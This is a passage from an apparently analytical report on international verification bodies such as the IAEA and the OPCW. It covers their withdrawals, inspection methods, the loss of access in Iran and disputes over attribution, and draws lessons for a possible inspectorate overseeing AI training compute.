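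Some dissatisfied members leave. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested whether withdrawals cause organisations to end, using records of 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted 136 deaths, excluding replacements and mergers, and their main models cover the 485 organisations with full data. On average, neither a single withdrawal nor several at once clearly raised the risk of death in the following year. Withdrawals preceded only 7% of the deaths.

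Their explanation is that a state usually leaves because its preferences have drifted away from those of the other members. The remaining members may still be content, and may find it easier to agree without the outlier. But the result offers limited reassurance, because the hazard ratio for any withdrawal is 1.6, with a range from about 0.4 to 6.3. The data are therefore compatible with either a helpful effect or a very harmful one.

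The departure of a founding member is more dangerous. It multiplies the risk of death by about 5.3, with a range of 1.4 to nearly 20. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think an organisation loses legitimacy and institutional memory when a founder leaves, but they add that the exit may be a symptom of decline. The International Tin Council, which tried to hold up the price of tin, lost the United States and Brazil in 1982 after new technology had cut demand. It died in 1990, and might well have died even if both had stayed.

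Surprisingly, organisations that lost an economically powerful member seemed to last longer. The coefficient of −36.989 would mean that such a departure cuts the risk of death to less than a ten-thousand-trillionth of its usual level, and no real effect is that large. Coefficients of this size usually appear when a group contains no deaths in the period the model examines, here the year after the announcement. The plain count is more informative. Of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member, 44 survived and 5 eventually died.

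The definition of "powerful" here is also broad, since it includes any state with one of the three largest economies in its organisation. In a small African or Latin American body, that could be a country with a fairly modest economy.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas looked at individual cases to explain why organisations survived. About half of the powerful states that left eventually returned. The United States announced its withdrawal from UNESCO in 1983, complaining of uncontrolled spending, and returned two decades later after reforms. South Africa left several organisations that opposed apartheid and rejoined after apartheid ended, although those organisations had not reformed to win it back. In other cases, the remaining members supported the organisation. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, cut staff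 and reorganised. Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money.

The International Bauxite Association, whose members mined the ore for aluminium, had no such recovery. Australia, which produced 30% of the world's supply, announced its departure in 1991. Funding problems followed, and the remaining members dissolved the association a few years later. An AI body that lost the United States or China would be in a similar position. UNESCO could run schools programmes without American membership, but neither of the two leading AI powers would have much reason to keep to a training limit if the other left. If the body continued with its remaining members, it would still count as a survivor in these statistics.

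### Organisations that exist without working

The international commissions for the rivers Elbe and Oder never met again after Germany withdrew from them in 1936, though nobody formally dissolved them. Researchers can easily detect that an organisation has gone ten years without a meeting and count it as dead, but it is much harder for them to identify one that still meets and achieves nothing.

Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 as alive, dead or zombies. She counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she compared trade among the members with the amount predicted by a gravity model, which uses the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language or border. If the members traded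 less than predicted, she called the organisation a zombie. About 52% of the organisations were alive and functioning, nearly 38% were zombies, and around 10% were dead. Counting only the dead organisations would therefore have missed most of those that were not functioning.

The 38% may be too high, because a gravity model predicts roughly average trade, so some groups of countries will fall below the prediction whatever their organisations do. The measure can also miss useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on free trade but developed a well-regarded peacekeeping force. Even so, Gray's approach of comparing an organisation's results with an outside benchmark would suit a verification body better than counting its meetings or reports. For an AI body, the benchmark might be the total compute estimated from chip production, and the result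 the share of that compute inspectors could account for. If that share fell from 80% to 30% over ten years, the body would be becoming a zombie even if it inspected more sites each year.

Gray attributes an organisation's vitality mainly to the quality of its staff and their freedom to carry out policy without constant interference from governments. Organisations compete for capable people, and an unattractive headquarters location can put them off. The Caribbean Community placed its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was relatively prosperous. Guyana later grew poorer and more violent, and a review found that the secretariat struggled to fill senior posts and that promising young officials soon left. An AI inspectorate would face stiffer competition for staff, because AI developers most want to hire the same engineers who are best able to detect a hidden training run.

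## The International Atomic Energy Agency: unequal duties since 1957

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a useful comparison for an AI verification body because its members have had unequal duties from early on and it has kept operating while losing access to particular countries. It opened its seventieth annual conference in September 2026, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). By then, its inspectors had not seen Iran's most dangerous uranium for fifteen months.

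### What each group of states gave up

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, and it began work in 1957. Its job was to spread civilian nuclear technology while keeping that technology out of weapons. The two aims seem to conflict, because a country that learns to run a reactor also learns some of what it needs to make a bomb. But Elisabeth Roehrlich argues in her history of the agency, *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), that this double mandate made the agency acceptable to its members. A poor country with nothing to inspect had little reason to join an inspectorate, but the offer of training and equipment gave it one.

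For its first decade the agency was mainly a scientific and technical organisation. Inspection became central after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, so the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their arsenals. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, measurements and inspections to detect diversion of nuclear material. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five nuclear powers also promised in return to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline for this and provided no inspections to check it.

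India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and have nuclear weapons. The agency still inspects a few of their sites, so it has at least three sets of rules. The 2025 numbers below come from *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an account of the agency's yearly safeguards statement by the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

| Group | States | What inspectors may check |
|---|---|---|
| States with comprehensive safeguards | 182 | All nuclear material in the country |
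| Those that also accept the optional Additional Protocol | 138 of the 182 | Also places where the state has declared no nuclear material |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | 5 | Material at selected sites, which the state may withdraw |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Only the sites and materials named in separate agreements |

The nuclear powers gained the most and gave up the least, since they kept their weapons and faced fewer new rivals. Other states gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building nuclear weapons, which matters a good deal to a country that would otherwise have to join a regional arms race. Poorer members also got help with cancer treatment and crop breeding, among other things. But this help is less secure than their duties, because it depends largely on voluntary contributions, while the regular budget pays for inspections.

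### Why Washington and Moscow backed it

The Soviet Union was at first unenthusiastic about strict safeguards, and India objected that inspectors would visit poorer countries but not the nuclear powers. The Soviet Union came to support them in the 1960s because it feared a West German bomb and had seen China, a former ally, test one.

Coe and Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), explain the nonproliferation treaty as collusion between the superpowers. Each wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and could do so more easily with the other's help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a superpower gains 2 if one of its own allies gets the bomb and loses 5 if one of its rival's allies does. If both let an ally arm, each gets −3, and if both hold their allies back, each gets 0. But either could gain 2 by letting its ally arm while the other held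 back. Each therefore wants proof that the other's allies are not arming, and an international inspectorate can supply it.

The superpowers sometimes cooperated in this way. In 1977, Soviet officials warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and Western governments pressed it to stop. That decade, the United States also pushed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work on nuclear weapons. But the cooperation broke down when a superpower badly needed a particular ally. In the 1980s, Washington wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan and kept sending it aid despite evidence of a nuclear weapons programme.

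This arrangement also spared the superpowers most of the transparency-security trade-off. Inspectors visited reactors in West Germany and Japan, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to show them a warhead. The United States and China could copy this arrangement if they only wanted to keep frontier AI from third countries. If they limited their own training runs, they would have to let inspectors into their own data centres, and the nuclear bargain never required similar access from its sponsors.

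### How inspectors reach a conclusion

Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them to the agency, together with the design of every facility. Inspectors then compare the design with the actual building and make routine visits to check the accounts, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. The agency can also request a special inspection if it considers the state's information inadequate.

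To check the accounts, inspectors calculate how much material is missing over a given period:

M = B + A − R − E

B is the stock at the start, A is what came in, R is what went out, and E is the stock at the end. With perfect measurements and no diversion, M would be zero. But at a large plant, even a small percentage error amounts to a lot of material. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, and the error in its annual balance has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, about 260 kg must go missing before they have a 95% chance of noticing. The agency counts 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Calculating the balance more often helps, but accounting alone cannot protect such a plant. The checks on AI compute described earlier have the same weakness.

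Inspectors also work from random samples. The number of items they must check is roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)),

where N is the number of items in the store, d is the number a cheater would have to tamper with, and β is the chance of missing all of them. Take a store of 200 canisters, each holding 5 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The agency's yardstick for a uranium bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, so a cheater would have to empty five canisters. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the five, inspectors must open 74.

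Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating this work on every visit. If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded nobody at the door, the last count is still valid. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. In 2025 it had nearly 1,400 cameras in place and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

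The agency aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA 2026). It also accepts intelligence from member states, which helps inspectors decide where to look. Only a few members have much intelligence to offer, so the agency depends partly on states that have their own reasons for suspecting a rival.

At the end of each year, the agency draws conclusions state by state. For 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use, which means it had also found no sign of hidden material. For another 63 states with the Additional Protocol and 32 without it, the agency concluded only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use. It could draw no conclusion for eleven states with little or no nuclear activity, because they still use an old agreement that restricts what inspectors can ask for.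 The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) points out that the agency's Board of Governors revised that agreement more than twenty years ago.

If inspectors find a serious breach, the matter goes to the agency's 35-member Board. The states most advanced in nuclear technology hold thirteen of the seats, so the leading powers are always represented, but none of them has a veto. Under the agency's founding statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council, but the statute sets no deadline, as ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes. The Security Council can then impose sanctions if nine of its members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, a limitation that Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, thinks advocates of an AI version should take seriously.

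### Who pays

The agency employs about 2,500 people, and its regular budget in the mid-2020s was a little over €400 million a year. Safeguards took more than a third of that. In 2025 this paid for nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks at more than 1,400 sites. That is about two checks per site, at an average cost of roughly €100,000 a site. The number of sites keeps growing. It was just over 1,300 a year earlier, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

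Members pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies. The United States contributes about a quarter, and for decades the agency also shielded poorer members from much of the cost of safeguards. This fits Dai's expectation that the states with most to gain from monitoring will pay for most of it. Paying the most also gives the United States considerable influence. In 1982, the year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the agency's conference rejected Israel's credentials. The United States walked out, withheld its contributions and returned the following year. According to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds newsletter, Iran's diplomats say declassified documents show that Washington had also used budget threats to prevent Israel's full suspension.

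### How Iraq and North Korea exposed the limits of safeguards

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency's inspectors visited regularly. Those inspectors had checked the material Iraq declared and found it in order, while scientists worked on the bomb in other buildings on the site.

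The agency's main response was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium). Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. A few particles of highly enriched uranium on a wall can contradict a declaration even after the state has removed the equipment.

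The Additional Protocol took six years to write. It remains optional because the Board cannot impose new duties on states that signed a narrower agreement. By mid-2025, 144 states had it in force, according to the IAEA, but 44 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards did not. Six years would be too slow for an AI body, and a member that benefited from a gap in its rules could refuse to close it.

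In North Korea the inspectors did find the problem. The country told them in 1992 that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium only once, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so more than once. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold waste from the extraction. The agency asked to inspect the sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

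North Korea suspended that decision and froze its plutonium production under a deal with Washington the following year. When the deal collapsed, it expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal again. It tested a bomb in 2006. Any member may legally leave the treaty on three months' notice, so a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and keep it after leaving. North Korea also started cheating long before it left, as the simple game in the second section predicted.

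The agency has been unable to draw any conclusion about North Korea since then, according to Elbalad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة*. It still prepares to return, and listed this among its priorities in its *Safeguards in 2025*. No other state has left the treaty, although two decades have passed since North Korea did. This suggests that its departure did not persuade many others that inspection was pointless.

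### How inspectors lost access to Iran

Iran hid parts of its nuclear programme until the early 2000s. After these were exposed, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and then to the 2015 nuclear deal.

Under the deal, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations but far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops, which ordinary safeguards do not cover. In return, other states lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own. Iran was still expected to accept the same inspections for a much smaller reward, and over the next few years it took back its concessions one at a time.

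| Date | What happened | What inspectors could reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | The deal took effect | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and, on request, undeclared places |
| February 2021 | Iran ended the extra access | Declared sites |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | At first nothing, then many undamaged sites by November |
| February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again | At first nothing, then only the Bushehr power station |

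Ordinary safeguards kept working for more than four years after the extra access ended. In June 2025, just before the strikes, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That amount contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. But inspectors had not been able to count newly made centrifuges since 2021, so they knew much more about the uranium than about the machines that could enrich it.

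On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) recounts that Iran had just declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began. They never got there and still don't know exactly where the plant is.

In September 2025, Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites by 19 November (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding details of the missing uranium, and Iran ended the agreement within hours. After the second round of attacks, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026. Grossi then said inspections would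 go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By late November they had not resumed at the bombed sites.

Satellites could fill only part of the gap. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. Satellite images can show trucks coming and going, but inspectors would need to enter the tunnels to check whether the canisters were still there. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site. The agency's goal was to detect a diversion within a month, but by the end of November 2026 it had been unable to check for more than seventeen months.

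### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran's deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors would not return until the war was over for good, and that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). The fear has some basis, because inspectors would have to record which halls and machines had survived, and their reports go to a Board on which the United States sits. In the terms of the earlier game, the strikes sharply raised k, the cost of being inspected. Coe and Vaynman described a similar fear in Iraq in the 1990s.

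Iran also kept inspectors away from undamaged sites other than Bushehr, which concern about bomb damage does not explain. It may fear that those sites will be attacked next, or it may be withholding access to use in negotiations. Its president told an American broadcaster in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief added the condition that the agency first condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

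*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, adds that Iran's treaty duties are separate from the 2015 deal and that no clause suspends them pending a political statement from the agency. This legal argument is strong, and the agency has said repeatedly that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, but it does not remove the security risk that Iran describes.

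Russia's invasion has also put Ukraine's nuclear sites in danger, but Ukraine continues to cooperate with inspectors. They cannot verify some of its material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control, but they still drew a conclusion for 2025 and found nothing to suggest a weapons programme. Ukraine has an interest in that finding because Russia has accused it of nuclear plots. An attack therefore need not end inspections if the state under attack expects to benefit from the inspectors' reports. Iran has less reason to expect this, whether because it has something to hide or because it doubts that a clean report would stop the bombing.

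The failure to verify is not itself evidence that Iran has diverted uranium to a weapon. Iran denies that it wants one, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities. An AI body that lost access would also have to explain the difference between being unable to verify compliance and finding a violation. If it honestly reported that it could not tell whether a state was complying, rivals that already suspected that state might treat the report as an accusation.

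### How the agency survived the loss

The agency carried on almost everywhere else. It drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states in 2024, according to the IAEA, and for 179 in 2025. The total rose because four small states, including Grenada, replaced their outdated agreements. In the same year, inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, which was enough for ten bombs. The eleven states without a conclusion all had the old agreement, so Iran must be among the 179, even though the agency could reach no conclusion about material at several of Iran's main sites. The total counts every state equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious the loss in Iran was.

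The Board's response to Iran depended more on the great powers than on what inspectors did. In 2006, Russia and China voted with the Western powers to report Iran to the Security Council, which then imposed sanctions. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the Board postponed its report to the Council three times. It voted to send the report in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

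The agency followed the same procedure both times, but by the second, Washington had lost the backing of Moscow and Beijing. This supports the collusion account and suggests that an inspectorate can keep producing findings after the partnership that gave them force has ended.

The agency's credibility has suffered less than its access. Russia and China called the decision to report Iran legally baseless and political, but they were objecting to how the Board used the finding. Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel. Whether or not that is true, the accusation gives other states with sensitive sites a reason to ask what happens to the information inspectors collect.

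### Whether the bargain is unjust and unstable

Critics of the treaty have a good deal of evidence. The five nuclear powers still have their arsenals more than half a century after promising to negotiate disarmament. India, which never joined the treaty, tested nuclear weapons, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with it anyway. The agency's conference has declared that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, yet the United States attacked Iran's and kept its seat on the Board.

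The charge of instability follows from these cases. North Korea left, built a bomb and has not suffered strikes like those on Iran, which remained a member and had not built one. Another government might conclude that building a bomb would be safer than accepting inspectors. But North Korea had other protection, including artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. A state that tried to copy it would have to survive the dangerous years before its first weapon worked.

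Defenders reply that nearly every state has joined the treaty and only one has left. At the end of 2025, only three members without nuclear weapons had not brought their safeguards agreements into force, and two of them, Guinea and Somalia, have since done so. But Gruber's argument about go-it-alone power suggests that states may join a body even if they think its terms are unfair.

The Additional Protocol is better evidence, because states can remain in the treaty without it. By accepting it, 138 states without nuclear weapons agreed to more inspection than the treaty required. Many of them had few sites to inspect, so it added little extra burden, and some were under pressure from allies or suppliers.

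Some of the states that object most to the nuclear powers' privileges have chosen to keep the inspections that came with the same unequal bargain. More than seventy states have joined a separate treaty, adopted in 2017, that bans nuclear weapons for everyone and requires its members to maintain the safeguards they already have with the agency.

Most states could not build a bomb soon even if they wanted to, so their compliance is weak evidence that the bargain is stable. Germany, Japan and South Korea are better evidence because they have the industry to build one, yet they have stayed in for decades and have the Additional Protocol in force. All three also have American protection, however. If they came to doubt it, they would have more reason to build a bomb, and the agency could detect their preparations but could not give them a reason to stop.

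## Chemical weapons and nuclear test bodies: equal duties, unequal means

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, whereas the nuclear treaty let five members keep the weapon it denied to everyone else. After the convention took effect in 1997, the United States and Russia declared the world's two largest stocks of chemical weapons and destroyed them while international inspectors watched. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

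The great powers could accept an equal rule on chemical weapons partly because they had little use for them. Soldiers can protect themselves with masks and suits, the wind can carry gas back to the side that released it, and a state with nuclear weapons does not need nerve gas to deter an attack. The leading AI states value frontier AI far more than the great powers valued chemical weapons. The Convention is therefore better evidence of how a body works once its members have equal duties than of whether the United States and China would accept such duties.

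### What chemical inspectors can see

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), like the nuclear agency, starts its verification with members' declarations. Members declare any chemical weapons they hold and the factories that made them. They also declare civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, because many weapon ingredients also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

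Inspectors then visit the plants to check the declarations. According to the American Chemical Society, they carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. Every member has the same duty to open its plants, but a country without a chemical industry has few or none to open.

A company may fear that inspectors will learn its recipes, and an army may fear that they will see its other weapons. The Convention addresses this through managed access, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see. The state may lock away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A state that uses these limits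 must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way.

Random selection keeps most of a site private, but inspectors can miss banned work as a result. If they may enter six of a site's twenty buildings and the banned work takes place in one, they have a 30% chance of choosing it. If the work takes place in three, the chance of choosing at least one of them is about 68%.

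A test that shows only whether a banned substance is present comes close to the perfect monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's model. Chemists can build such a test because each molecule has properties that identify it. A forbidden training run is harder to test for in this way because it looks much like a permitted one.

### The inspection nobody requests

Routine inspections cover only the sites a state has declared. For other sites, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, the OPCW's 41-member governing board, vote within twelve hours to stop it, so even a great power would need 31 votes to block a visit.

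The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. It can then keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours, about five days in all. Inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, and traces of nerve agent are hard to remove from a building in that time. But data centre staff could stop a training run and erase its logs within minutes. Short notice would therefore do little for an AI inspectorate unless it already had records that the operator could not alter.

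No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect, though the OPCW completed a trial one in the United States in 2001. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of hiding a chemical weapons programme but has never asked inspectors to look for it. In April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a suspected chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

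An accuser can take milder steps first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask the Council to clear up a doubt about another member's compliance. If it is still not satisfied after sixty days, it can request a special session of all members.

An accuser may not request an inspection because a failed search would help the accused. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival has a hidden store, and inspectors would have an even chance of finding one if it existed. If they found nothing, the government should still put the chance that the store exists at two-thirds, but the rival would claim that the inspectors had proved its innocence. The accuser would also have to reveal some of what its spies knew, and might face a demand to inspect its own military sites in return.

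The right to request an inspection did not deter Syria from cheating. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and still had undeclared weapons when its government fell in 2024. The right might still deter other states, even if nobody uses it.

### How members removed a director-general

A powerful member can also pressure the people who run an inspectorate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general, and members unanimously reappointed him in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and told him to resign. He refused, and the United States failed to win enough votes on the Executive Council to censure him. It then called a special session of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

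Bustani believed that the real reason for his dismissal was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there while Washington was building a case against Saddam Hussein. American officials denied this. In 2003, when the OPCW already had a new director-general, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages. The tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, reasoned that international officials cannot be independent if member states can remove them at will.

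Dismissing Bustani required two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so the 43 abstentions did not count. If eighteen of the abstaining governments had voted no, he would have kept his job. Many of the governments that abstained may have disliked the campaign against him but not wanted a quarrel with Washington.

The OPCW kept its legal existence and its access to sites. The effect on its credibility is harder to judge, because nobody can observe which inquiries later directors avoided for fear of losing their jobs. An AI body could reduce this danger by giving its head a single fixed term and allowing dismissal only if an independent tribunal confirms misconduct.

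### The vote to name those responsible

When chemical attacks continued in Syria after 2013, the OPCW could establish whether somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no authority of its own to identify the attacker. A joint investigation with the United Nations identified attackers for two years, until the Security Council failed to renew its mandate in November 2017.

Britain and thirty other states then proposed that the OPCW do it alone. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that members adopted the proposal in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24. Russia, China, Iran, India and South Africa were among those against. McLeish, in *Chemical weapons*, counts 26 abstentions. Abstentions did not count as votes, so the supporters made up 77% of the vote but only 42% of the membership. As in Bustani's case, eighteen of the abstaining governments could have blocked the decision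 by voting no.

Russia made two main objections in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018). The first was that no part of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame, so members would have to amend the Convention first. The second was that identifying a guilty state is part of coercing it, which only the Security Council may do. Russia could have blocked either route, because it has a veto in the Security Council and an amendment to the Convention fails if a single member votes against it.

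The supporters replied that the Convention already gave members the power they needed. The decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), cites articles that let members decide any matter within the treaty's scope and require the OPCW's staff to report doubts about compliance that they cannot resolve. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* reports that Ahmet Üzümcü, then director-general, said the OPCW would pass its findings to the Security Council and its own Executive Council for further action.

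The supporters had the better argument about coercion, because a finding does not compel anyone to do anything. Russia's point about consent is harder to dismiss, because states had joined a body whose inspectors checked declarations and investigated reported attacks. Some states that were not close allies of Russia also disliked the change, including Malaysia, which called it a "rushed job".

The new power was also unequal. The decision affirms that those responsible for any chemical attack on a member's territory should be identified, but it sets up investigations only for Syria. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) explains that a general power to name attackers was "out of the question" in 2018 and that extending the power to any other country would require a new decision. Many governments could therefore support the proposal without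 exposing themselves to the same investigations.

Outside Syria, the OPCW can give technical support to a member that requests help with its own investigation. OPCW experts have confirmed riot-control gas in samples from the front line in Ukraine, but they did not name who had used it. Wasil notes that the OPCW did not open an official investigation of Russia after the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024.

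### What majority voting achieved

The dispute over attribution soon spread to the budget. In October 2018, a budget that included the new attribution work won 27 votes on the Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The full membership passed it in November by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. It was the first time the OPCW had voted on a budget, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*. The treaty's review conference, which also met in November, ended without an agreed report. France issued a declaration on behalf of 57 states, and Russia issued a rival one on behalf of 26.

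Russia's opposition went beyond speeches. McLeish recounts that in April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers near the OPCW's headquarters preparing to hack into its network, and escorted them out of the country.

No member left over the vote, although Russia's delegate had compared the OPCW to a sinking ship, according to Oman Observer's *OPCW can now identify users of toxic arms*. By January 2026, its investigators had issued five reports identifying those responsible for seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Majority voting preserved the OPCW's ability to name attackers, which Russia or Syria could have blocked under a consensus rule. But members no longer routinely reached consensus, and the dissenting minority included some of the world's most populous countries.

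The vote could not get investigators into Syria, because President Bashar al-Assad's government refused to deal with the team. The team relied instead on interviews, satellite images, earlier samples and fragments of munitions. In 2021, members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights (Asharq Al-Awsat). The Convention forbids expelling a member, and the suspension did not persuade Assad to open more sites.

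An AI body that used majority voting might likewise be able to publish findings against a leading power, but it could not use a vote to get its inspectors into that power's data centres. Majorities might also be harder to win than they were against Syria, which was poor, isolated and dependent on Russian support. Many governments would hesitate to vote against the country that supplied their AI chips or services.

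### Inspectors return to Syria

The OPCW got much wider access after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors back, and they have kept a continuous presence since November 2025. Information given to the OPCW suggests that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

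Inspectors and their Syrian counterparts visited eight undeclared locations around the turn of the year and collected 15 samples (OPCW (2026)). A sample from an earlier visit to one of these locations had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under its verification since 2014, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. Defence24 reports that the bombs contained no chemical agent and that 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about Syria's original declaration were still open. In late November, the OPCW said its inspectors had found more equipment probably linked to the chemical weapons programme, and Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents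 (Asharq Al-Awsat).

These discoveries support what OPCW inspectors had told members for a decade but could not prove, that Syria's declaration was incomplete. In July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal with 67 sponsors (DW), so members who had disagreed about Syria for years could still agree once its government cooperated.

In September, Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that Moscow still had "reasonable doubts" about the violations that the OPCW attributed to Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The hidden bombs show that Syria's declaration was false, but they do not prove who carried out any particular attack.

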